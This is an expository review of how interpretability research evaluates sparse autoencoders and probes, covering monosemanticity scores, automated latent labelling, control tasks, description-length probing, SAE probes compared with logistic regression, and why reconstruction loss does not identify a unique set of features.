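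Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, attribute the differences in level to how close together each encoder places its vectors. Random pairs of images from their test set have an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3, and MS followed the same order whichever model the SAE came from. An MS of 0.5 would be high with DINOv3 but about what random pairs give with CLIP. Subtracting the encoder's average similarity would correct the zero point, but it would not settle the disagreement over the red latent and the bus latent. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), which applies MS to 50 latents, also cautions that the score reflects geometric coherence and is a poor guide to how interpretable a latent's label is.

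Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no outside encoder. They define the similarity of two images as the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on either. A latent's score is the average similarity between images that activate it. In 16 of 18 SAE configurations trained on DINOv3, this score had a correlation above 0.75 with MS, so the two probably capture some of the same structure. But the score evaluates an SAE's latents with a similarity measure built from those same latents. If an SAE splits "dog" into five latents that fire together, any two photos of dogs share five latents where they might have shared one, and all five scores rise. A latent for red would tend to score low because red things appear in many settings, even if it fires on nothing else.

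### Finding a labelled concept in few latents

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, start from human labels. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) measures how far a single latent captures a given concept, such as toxic language. The user collects texts that people have marked as toxic or not, computes the latents for each text, and trains a decision tree to predict the label from them. The tree's first split uses the most informative latent, and the accuracy of that split alone is a₀. The user then removes this latent and trains a new tree, whose first split has accuracy a₁. The local score, 2(a₀ − a₁), is 1 if the best latent is perfect and the others are no better than chance. The global score is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from adding further latents to the first. For each concept,

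FMS = a₀ × (local + global) / 2

and the final figure is the average over concepts. One published SAE for the language model Llama 3 has a₀ = 0.75, a local score of 0.10 and a global score of 0.79. These give an FMS of about 0.33, which the paper rounds to 0.34.

If none of the latents carries any information about the concept, FMS is 0.25 rather than 0. Accuracy then stays at 0.5 however many latents the tree uses, so the local score is 0, but the global score is 1 because further latents add nothing. The ordinary SAEs in the paper average 0.27. Their average a₀ of 0.70 shows that their latents do carry information, but FMS alone cannot distinguish a concept spread over many latents from one that is absent. Anyone using FMS should also report a₀ and the two component scores.

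FMS also tests whether a concept is captured by a single latent, not whether that latent responds only to that concept. A latent that fires on both toxic English and Korean recipes could get a perfect score on a dataset of English comments. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares a unit's activations across several labelled concepts and scores how far apart the distributions are. This comes closer to testing whether a unit responds to only one concept, but a concept missing from the labels still cannot affect the result.

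The labels also determine how finely concepts are divided. Härle and colleagues accept that a unit can be monosemantic under one definition of a concept and polysemantic under another. They suspect that toxicity scores low because it is broad, and suggest splitting it into narrower concepts such as hate speech and profanity. An SAE with a separate monosemantic latent for each of these would still score low on "toxicity".

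The same paper introduces G-SAE, an SAE whose training includes a penalty that ties chosen latents to labelled concepts. Its average FMS is 0.52, about twice that of the ordinary SAE. Because the training and the score use the same concepts, the higher score mainly shows that the training worked. Steering provides better evidence because the training did not directly optimise for it. In steering, researchers add a latent's direction to the model's activations to change what the model writes. G-SAE had a success rate of 0.72 at producing Shakespearean style, against 0.64 for the ordinary SAE.

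### Descriptions written by a language model

Automated interpretability replaces the human labels with text from a language model. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline of three models. The subject model contains the unit. The explainer receives texts on which the unit fires strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common. The evaluator uses only that description to predict the unit's behaviour on a set of texts. In the original version of the test, the evaluator predicts the unit's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. In many newer versions, it only classifies whether a text, or a highlighted part of it, fits the description.

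Before computing a score, the user must choose the explainer, the evaluator, their prompts, the collection of texts and the sample that the explainer sees. Boggust and colleagues showed the explainer five, ten or twenty top examples depending on the method, and used GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and evaluator. The score still depends on the real activations, so consistency between the two roles is not enough for a high score. But a vague explanation may score well because the same model wrote and read it, even if a person would predict different activations from it.

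Scoring rules also differ in which bad descriptions they catch. Suppose a latent fires on every colour word and the explainer calls it "the word red". If the evaluator writes new texts from this description, the latent fires on all of them and the description scores well. If the evaluator instead has to recognise texts on which the latent is known to fire, it misses those with "blue" or "green", and the description scores worse. The description "adjectives" is too broad, so it does well on the second test and badly on the first. Boggust and colleagues report both kinds of score, along with a third that checks the description against what the model writes when the unit is amplified or removed.

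A high score on all of them would still not prove that the unit has one meaning, because the score measures how well a description fits, and the description "colour words and the names of rivers" could predict the unit's firing perfectly. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and rate a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. They call for tests on hard negatives, which are texts that nearly fit the description but should not activate the unit, and for checks that the same description does not fit unrelated features equally well.

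In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object that using an explainer model means explaining one black box with another, and that the result varies with the prompt and the dataset. Their WeightLens method needs neither an explainer nor a dataset. It works on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. WeightLens compares a unit's input weights with the model's vector for each token, keeps the tokens that stand out, adds candidates from strongly connected units in earlier layers, and runs the model to confirm that each token activates the unit. For units that respond to particular tokens, the descriptions match or beat those from explainer models. But the method treats the model's vocabulary as the list of possible meanings, so it leaves out any unit whose firing depends on context.

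### Random directions and rotated axes

A direction that the network does not use might also get a good score, and researchers worried about this long before SAEs. In 2013, a common way to argue that a unit detects something was to examine the images that activated it most strongly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did this for single units of image classifiers and for random directions in the same layer. The images for random directions seemed to share a theme just as often, and the team concluded that single units were no more meaningful than random directions.

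In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and colours. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the area where it fired overlapped enough with the area marked for that concept. They then rotated the axes of a layer, which keeps all the information in it, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell sharply as the axes approached a random basis.

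These findings are compatible. Someone looking at a few images can name any theme that comes to mind, and images that lie far along any direction have something in common in the network's representation. Bau and colleagues fixed the concepts and the required overlap in advance, so a random direction could fail, but a direction that detected something outside their list would have failed too. Anyone who computes a monosemanticity score can use the same control by also scoring random directions in the layer. Researchers have since run related comparisons on SAEs with random parts.

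### Word forms mistaken for concepts

A neuron's top examples can look coherent because they share a word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, consider neurons that fire for "bank" in both the financial and the river sense. Someone counting concepts would call such a neuron polysemantic and might attribute this to superposition, but an explainer given only sentences with "bank" could assign it a single label.

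Ait Hou and Hwa took 407 words with two clearly different senses from texts in which people had tagged each word's sense. In all nine models they tested, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more alike for the same word in different senses than for two synonyms in the same sense. This comparison involves no selection of neurons and could have had the opposite result, so it is good evidence that word form drives more of the overlap than shared meaning does.

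They then examined published SAEs for two small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. They counted a latent as sense-blind for a word if it fired for both senses with average activations less than half a standard deviation apart. Of the latents active for a given word, 18 to 36% were sense-blind, depending on the layer and the model. A GPT-2 dictionary four times as large gave similar figures. Ait Hou and Hwa describe these latents as monosemantic for a word form and not for a concept.

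However, a latent can fail to separate two senses of a word without tracking that word. The paper's main example, latent 5132 in a GPT-2 dictionary, fires on 47.5% of all inputs and is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". Its automatic label, about adjectives and adverbs of sound or scale, is surely wrong, but a latent that fires for so many unrelated words can hardly be a detector for one of them. The threshold is also loose for samples of about ten sentences per sense. A latent whose true averages for the two senses differ by 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect, would count as sense-blind roughly a quarter of the time.

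Ait Hou and Hwa use sense labels to define the sense-blind group, which they recognise could seem circular. They offer three defences, all about neurons rather than SAE latents. First, they looked for "form detectors" without using the sense labels, choosing neurons that fire consistently for one word and differently for others. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these were sense-blind. But a neuron that separates a word's senses fires less consistently across sentences containing that word, so the selection rule itself favours sense-blind neurons. The paper also gives no sense-blind rate for neurons in general to compare with the 67.3%.

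Next, they cite how accurately classifiers could identify the sense, which was 91.1% from sense-selective neurons, 68.9% from random ones and 41.9% from sense-blind ones. This order is nearly guaranteed if they chose and tested the neurons on the same sentences, and they mention no separate set. Finally, they replaced each group's activations with average values. Doing this to sense-selective neurons affected one sense much more than the other, which supports the claim that those neurons carry the sense. Doing it to sense-blind neurons had little effect, but the same was true of random neurons, so the test does not show what the sense-blind ones encode.

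They advise checking whether a latent's top examples share a word and, if so, testing the latent on other senses of that word. This is sound advice whatever the true percentage. Boggust and colleagues' structured language for descriptions helps here because the explainer has to choose between an exact string, the inflected forms of a word and a field of related meanings. A latent for the string "bank" then counts as monosemantic only if the list of permitted meanings includes strings.

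### Several descriptions for one unit

Most automatic labelling assumes that each unit has one meaning. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. Their method, PRISM, collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, turns each into a vector with a sentence-embedding model and sorts the vectors into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster from its 20 strongest texts. The unit counts as monosemantic if the five descriptions are similar and polysemantic if they are far apart. PRISM produced very different descriptions for one GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had called possibly monosemantic.

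This is progress, because the result can now contradict the single-meaning view. But the method fixes the number of clusters at five for every unit and relies on the embedding model to group texts and compare descriptions. A unit that fires on red things could again count as having one meaning or several, depending on whether that model gives more weight to colour or to kind of object. Kopf and colleagues found that using more clusters improved a unit's best description but made the average one worse.

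To test the descriptions, they had a language model write ten texts for each one and measured how reliably the unit fired more on these than on unrelated texts, with 0.5 as chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an older method that gives a single description. But the best of five benefits from having five attempts, and the average over all five was 0.65. For SAE latents in Gemma, the best description scored only 0.54 and the average was 0.43, while an existing method with one description reached 0.62. Scores fell to around chance when the team shuffled the texts or the descriptions, so the descriptions contain some information about their units. However, allowing several descriptions per unit did not always make them more accurate.

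CircuitLens, a second method from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, groups inputs by what caused the unit to fire. For each input, it lists the earlier transcoder units and attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that contributed most. It then clusters inputs with similar lists, without the user setting the number of clusters in advance. Two texts on different topics can share a cluster if the network processes them in the same way, a similarity that an embedding of the text alone would not capture. But the contributing transcoder units also come from learned dictionaries, so the number of meanings found for a unit depends partly on how finely those dictionaries divide the earlier layers.

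## Probe accuracy

A probe tests for a single property, which the researcher names in advance. To test whether a layer represents that a text is in French, for example, the researcher collects texts, labels each one as French or not, runs them through the network and records the layer's activations. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the total predicts the labels. The usual score is the share of correct predictions on texts kept out of training.

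A high score shows that a property can be read out linearly, but not that it is one of the network's own units. In the layer with one neuron for French and one for dogs, a linear probe gets 100% accuracy on both features of the two-feature list and on all three features of the rival list. For instance, "French without a dog" is true exactly when the first neuron's value minus the second's is above one half. Probe accuracy therefore can't be used to choose between the lists. The probe would do equally well on "French or a dog", which is on neither list.

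A high score also does not show that the network uses the property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that plays no part in later computation. Hu and colleagues cite a parallel from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. To show that a network uses a property, a researcher has to change the activation and see how the output responds.

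### Absent for one class of decoder

A low score is no easier to interpret than a high one. Two features that share one dimension are an example. In Shi and colleagues' version, the activation is a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Suppose each feature is independently 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest.

| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | max(h, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 |
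| 0 | 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |

The variance of f₁ is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the variance of h is twice that. The best linear estimate of f₁, 0.05 + h/2, explains half of its variance (R² = 0.5), because half of the variation in h comes from the other feature. A ReLU readout, max(h, 0), is wrong only when both features are on. Its mean squared error is 0.0025, so R² = 1 − 0.0025/0.0475, or about 0.95. The same holds for f₂ with max(−h, 0).

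The result also depends on whether the probe estimates a value or makes a yes/no decision. A linear classifier that predicts "f₁ is on" whenever h exceeds 0.5 is right on 99.75% of inputs, although linear regression explains only half the variance. But a linear classifier can also fail. If the property is "exactly one of the two features is on", a single threshold on h finds only half of the cases and linear regression has an R² of 0, even though the absolute value of h identifies every case correctly.

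A researcher who reports that a property is absent has shown at most that one class of decoder cannot recover it. For example, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

### Control tasks

A more flexible probe can find properties that a linear one misses, but it may also learn the task by itself. If the activations still identify each word, a large enough probe with enough training data can memorise which words are nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector depending on its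 sentence.

For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. Grammar is no help here. The probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang obtained these percentages on ELMo's first contextual layer:

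| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have similarly high accuracy, but the large probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because a probe of that size reaches 92.8% by memorisation.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which the probe can use as a shortcut to the tag. This is plausible, but it means selectivity doesn't measure the probe alone. A layer that keeps words easy to identify will have lower selectivity, even if it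 also represents parts of speech well.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this difficulty for a method that queries the language model through a prompt instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the mistaken assumption that activations cannot encode a random task. A random tag for each word is still a function of the word, so activations can encode it.

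A control task also rules out only the shortcut its designer thought of. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The paper scores probes by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where chance is 0.5. All 50 probes in the main analysis have a higher AUC than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. Position therefore does not explain their success, though some other shortcut still might.

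### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how hard the property is to learn. In its setup, a sender has the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The score is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to know every label.

In the version that is easier to compute, called the online code, the sender splits the labels into blocks. The first block costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so it costs one bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.014 bits at p = 0.99. They retrain after each block until they reach the end. If t₁ is the size of the first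 block and p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to a label in the next one, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i Σ log₂ p_i(label)

with the inner sum over the labels in block i + 1. A property that the probe learns from few examples has a short code, because accurate predictions begin early.

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with real and random tags. On ELMo's bottom layer, which contains word vectors without context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Code length ranked them more sensibly, at 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, compared with about 5,100 without any probe. On the first contextual layer the gap was wider, with 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. They also tried ten probe designs on the bottom layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags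 in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

Measuring code length is an improvement because a researcher no longer has to tune the probe's size by hand to see a difference. But the code length still depends on the kind of probe and how it learns. If a layer stores a property in a form that the probe learns slowly, the code will be long even if the network's later layers can easily use the property.

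### Comparison with an untrained network

Researchers can also run the same probe on a network with random weights. For part-of-speech tags, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained contextual layer on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. Most of the accuracy therefore did not depend on what ELMo had learned about context. The gap is wider for labelling phrases by type, where Voita and Titov found 86.4% for the trained first layer and 77.6% for a random one. Encoding the labels took 570 and 1,081 kilobits, respectively.

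However, code length does not always distinguish the trained network from the random one. On the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, a second kind of code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave 56.8 kilobits for the trained network's second layer and 54.3 for the random network's. The online code reversed the order, giving 55 and 65 kilobits.

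Linear probes do well on an untrained network because random transformations preserve a lot of information about the input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) draws on a mathematical result that, with enough random features, a linear readout can recover almost any smooth function of the input. In the paper's simulation, where the input encodes a point in a square, a linear probe recovered the point's two coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network only about 100 units wide.

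The team then studied DINOv3, a vision model, on drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Probes for the 12 coordinates that fix the figures' positions reached an average R² of 0.88 on the trained model and 0.33 on an untrained one. The untrained model's score rose to 0.66 when the team tuned the probe's penalty on large weights instead of fixing it in advance. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this kind of penalty among the choices that can change a probe's accuracy, along with the optimiser, early stopping, the handling of unbalanced classes and the split between training and test data. A higher score on a trained network than on an untrained one is therefore convincing only if the researcher has tuned both probes equally well.

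Kutluozen and colleagues also measure reverse predictivity, the share of the variance in the activations that a linear function of the named properties can predict. If a layer has 100 independent coordinates of equal variance and one of them equals the property, the forward R² is 1 but the reverse R² is 0.01. No single property could score higher in such a layer, so the team also divides the result by the highest value that the layer allows. In one of two drawing styles, the positions reached 35% of this ceiling in DINOv3 and 5% in the untrained network. Training had clearly increased the positions' share, but most of the variance still came from something else.

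A property can be a feature of the network and still have a low reverse score. If a layer stores thousands of features in superposition, each one accounts for little of the variance, and Kutluozen and colleagues accept that their measure undervalues such features. The score also depends on the list of properties. In two of six cases on standard image benchmarks, changing how the team coded the properties as numbers changed whether the trained model beat the untrained one.

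Transfer between conditions is a more useful check on a single probe. When the team trained the probes on one drawing style and tested them on the other, the average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained network. The trained model's directions therefore carried over in part, so the probes did not rely entirely on details of one style. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) sets a stricter condition for probes of 25 language models. A grammaticality probe should transfer to kinds of grammatical error it was not trained on and fail on properties that merely correlate with grammaticality. Passing this test is good evidence that a probe detects grammaticality, because a probe that had picked up a correlated property could easily fail.

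### Sparse probing of SAE latents

An ordinary probe combines all the coordinates of an activation, so it can succeed even if no single unit matches the property. A k-sparse probe can use at most k coordinates. Shi and colleagues describe how Gurnee and colleagues (2023) used k-sparse probes to look for more than a hundred properties in the neurons of language models, and found individual neurons that detect contexts such as French text or program code.

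When researchers apply probes to SAE latents, they test whether a few latents match their concept, rather than whether the activation carries a property. As with FMS, a low score can mean that the SAE has missed the concept or split it among many latents, but it may also mean that the network uses different concepts from the researcher's.

In a large dictionary, a latent may score highly by chance. Suppose each latent fires on a random half of the inputs, and a researcher has 20 labelled examples. The chance that a given latent matches all 20 labels is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Some published SAEs have about a million latents, so on average about one would match every label despite having nothing to do with the concept. Real latents fire much more rarely and are not independent, so the exact figure would differ, but the problem is the same. Testing on new examples exposes a chance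 match, because the chosen latent would be right on only about half of them.

New examples do not help when the dataset itself has a quirk, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports two such cases. One latent separated AI-written from human-written texts with an AUC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. Another latent identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.782, although its automatic description was "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations". Here the description could also be wrong, since the paper reports a latent that identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989 but was labelled as being about the names of researchers.

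### SAE probes against logistic regression

If SAE latents are close to the concepts a network uses, a probe built from them should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets with yes/no labels, mainly using the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they chose the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

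The team compared the results with what a careful practitioner could achieve without an SAE. This practitioner tries five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, on the raw activations, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and reports its AUC on separate test data. The team then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the procedure. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average gain with few training examples or unbalanced classes. When the team corrupted some training labels and compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, the SAE probes did no better.

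SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC dropped to 0.64 on French translations of those sentences. The latent did not fire on the French phrase.

Earlier work had reported a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce one. When all methods used only the last token of a text, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text and the baselines still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines also combined information across tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that weak baselines may not explain every positive result, because the studies also differ in their models,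 data, choice of latents and classifiers.

One result was more favourable to SAEs. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single latent often fired on sentences that the dataset wrongly labelled as grammatical. On the examples where a majority of three language models disagreed with the original label, this latent did much better than logistic regression trained on the original labels. Across all examples the two were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. The team also found many of the same mislabelled sentences using logistic regression.

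These comparisons are good evidence about how useful current SAEs are for classification, but weaker evidence about whether their latents are the network's features. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its latents can lose information that a probe could still use from the raw activation. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even the true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and would like to see the test repeated on models trained on board games, where the features are known.

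### When the property is the point

Someone who only wants a detector can ignore many of these problems. For a company that wants to flag toxic comments, deciding in advance what counts as toxic is part of the task. The company doesn't need toxicity to be a natural unit of the network, or the network to use it. It cares how well the probe flags new comments, which held-out accuracy measures. The score isn't circular, because it could have come out low.

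The company still has to check that the test data resemble the comments the detector will be used on. A detector of AI-written text that relies on the final full stop would pass a test on its own dataset and fail elsewhere. SAE latents can be convenient for finding such shortcuts, because public databases already describe many latents. Kantamneni and colleagues found the full-stop problem this way, though they could also find it by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most strongly. Lamsiyah and colleagues also see a use for SAEs in exploration, when researchers do not yet know which property to probe for.

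## Why good reconstruction does not pick out one set of features

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has named. An SAE needs no labels, so the features it finds depend on its training objective. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe the standard one. If x̂ is the reconstruction of activation x and z_j is the strength of latent j, training minimises the average of

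‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j z_j

The strengths cannot be negative, and their sum is called the L1 penalty. The user picks λ, which sets the penalty's weight in training. Each latent's direction must have length one. Otherwise training could double the direction's length and halve the latent's strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

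Researchers usually grade the result on two scores. One is explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. The other, loss recovered, measures the effect on the language model. The researcher replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, runs the rest of the model and records its loss at predicting text, L_SAE. The score is

(L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

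where L_original is the loss of the untouched model and L_ablated is the loss after the researcher has wiped out the layer's activations. Zero ablation sets them to zero, and mean ablation sets them to their average. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the SAE raises it to 3.3. If zero ablation gives a loss of 10, the SAE recovers 96%. If mean ablation gives a loss of 5, the same SAE recovers 85%. Makelov and colleagues use the mean. Zeros often do more damage, because they can lie far from anything the network normally produces, and this makes the SAE look better.

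SAE designers commonly plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with less error at a given L0. This comparison is circular as evidence about features, because training optimises both quantities. Loss recovered is a little more independent, since training does not target the language model's loss. But it depends only on the reconstruction x̂, so two dictionaries with the same reconstructions get the same score whatever directions they contain. The true features do not always score better than wrong ones on these metrics, so a good score is not good evidence that a dictionary has found them.

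### When a wrong list has the lower loss

If the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1, they sum to the activation (1, 1) and have an L1 penalty of 2. A single composite latent with direction (1, 1)/√2 and strength √2 reconstructs the same activation exactly, with an L1 penalty of about 1.41. It also has a lower L0, the number of active latents, at 1 instead of 2, so both measures favour the composite over the true features.

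This is a general problem. Because every direction has length one, the strengths in an exact reconstruction add up to at least the length of x. A single latent pointing in the direction of x reaches that minimum. With unlimited latents, the exact dictionary with the lowest total strength would therefore have one latent for every direction in which the data lie. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches the same conclusion for an idealised SAE whose encoder always finds the best strengths. Such a dictionary is a lookup table of the combinations that occur, and it would score very well on both sparsity and reconstruction.

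Real dictionaries have a limited number of latents, so a composite has to be useful often enough to displace another latent. This happens easily when one feature implies another. Suppose (1, 0) stands for "dog" and (0, 1) for "poodle", and every text about a poodle is also about a dog. The activations are then (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Two latents with directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 reconstruct all of them exactly, with a lower sparsity penalty than the true features. The latent that appears to represent "dog" is then inactive on texts about poodles, a failure that researchers call feature absorption.

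Dorrell derives a broader rule, that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when another one is firing. In feature splitting, a small SAE may have one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, where a larger one has separate latents for its digits and its letters. Dorrell points out that the objective would break up a hierarchy of general and specific features even if the network had one, so the split is weak evidence that the network has no general category of base64.

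Makelov and colleagues constructed artificial activations with 100 dimensions that form two round clouds, centred on μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. The right SAE for these data seems to be one with a single latent per cloud. They calculated the lowest loss that such an SAE could reach at each penalty. Then they drew 1,000 directions at random from the same clouds and used them as a dictionary, tuning only an overall scale in the encoder. The random dictionary had the lower total loss across the range of penalties at which the two-latent SAE still worked. SAEs with many latents that they trained on these data also learned solutions with many active latents.

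The width of the clouds explains much of this. The average squared length of a point is 104, and the line through the two centres accounts for only about 5 of that. Two latents on that line cannot reconstruct the rest, while a thousand random directions can reconstruct some of it. It is fair to object that these activations are not sparse sums of features and that the random directions come from the data. But researchers do not know how much of a real network's activation is dense variation of this kind.

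The team meant the example to explain something they had seen in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. Which name comes first has only two possible values, but SAEs trained on one attention head split this property among ten or more latents with no clear meaning. The team cautions that this is not necessarily a failure, since the best sparse description may not include that property.

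The same attention head carried both names, and removing either one changed the output by about the same amount. The SAEs often had a latent for every name in Mary's role, but never for more than 22 names in John's. The directions for Mary's role were slightly longer, and when the team shortened them, more latents for John's role appeared. Squared error rewards an SAE for capturing whatever is large in the activation, which may not be what matters most to the network.

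### What would make the features unique

Features are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one set of them, apart from order, sign and scale. This question arose earlier in research on disentanglement, which aims to learn separate factors, such as shape and colour, from unlabelled data. Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that assuming the factors are independent is not enough, because infinitely many other sets of independent factors mix all the original ones and still give data with the same distribution. For example, rotating two independent bell-curve variables with equal variance by 45 degrees gives two more independent bell-curve variables. Without labels, identifying the factors requires further assumptions about the data and the model.

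SAEs rely on the further assumption that features are sparse. If two features are usually zero, most nonzero activations lie along one of two lines. Rotating the axes would turn many one-feature activations into two-feature ones, so the original axes can be distinguished from the rotated ones.

Sparsity makes the feature strengths unique only if the directions are sufficiently independent. Suppose no activation uses more than k features. If two different combinations gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2k directions that cancel out. So the strengths are unique if no set of up to 2k directions can cancel out, which *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) calls the spark condition. In the layer with one neuron for French and one for dogs, the three-feature list satisfies this condition if only one feature is active at a time. The condition fails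 if two can be active, because "French" plus "dog" gives the same activation as "both together".

Nobody can check every set of 2k directions in a large dictionary, so theorists often use a simpler condition on overlap. If no two directions have an absolute cosine above c, a 2003 theorem of Donoho and Elad guarantees unique strengths when k, the number of active directions, is below (1 + 1/c)/2. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, c is at least 0.020 by the Welch bound, so the guarantee covers at most 25 active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) puts a good L0, the average number of active latents, at around 200 for such dictionaries. The strengths may still be unique for most activations that occur, but this theorem does not show that they are.

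All of this assumes that the directions are known and concerns only the strengths. For the directions to be unique too, features have to occur in enough different combinations, because no amount of data can separate two features that always appear together.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give several reasons why ordinary SAEs fall short of these conditions. Because strengths cannot be negative, an SAE often learns two latents that point in opposite directions, and these overlap as much as two directions can. The encoder is usually a single linear map followed by a cutoff, which may be too simple to find the best sparse code even with the right dictionary. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs.

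Their remedy is an SAE that allows negative strengths and limits how much sparse combinations of latents can stretch or shrink. Checking all combinations is impossible, so they check only those that the data produce. They report lower reconstruction error and more consistent results between training runs. They define identifiability as agreement between runs and describe it as a prerequisite for finding the true features, but it is not enough to show that the features are true, because two runs with the same objective could agree on the same composites.

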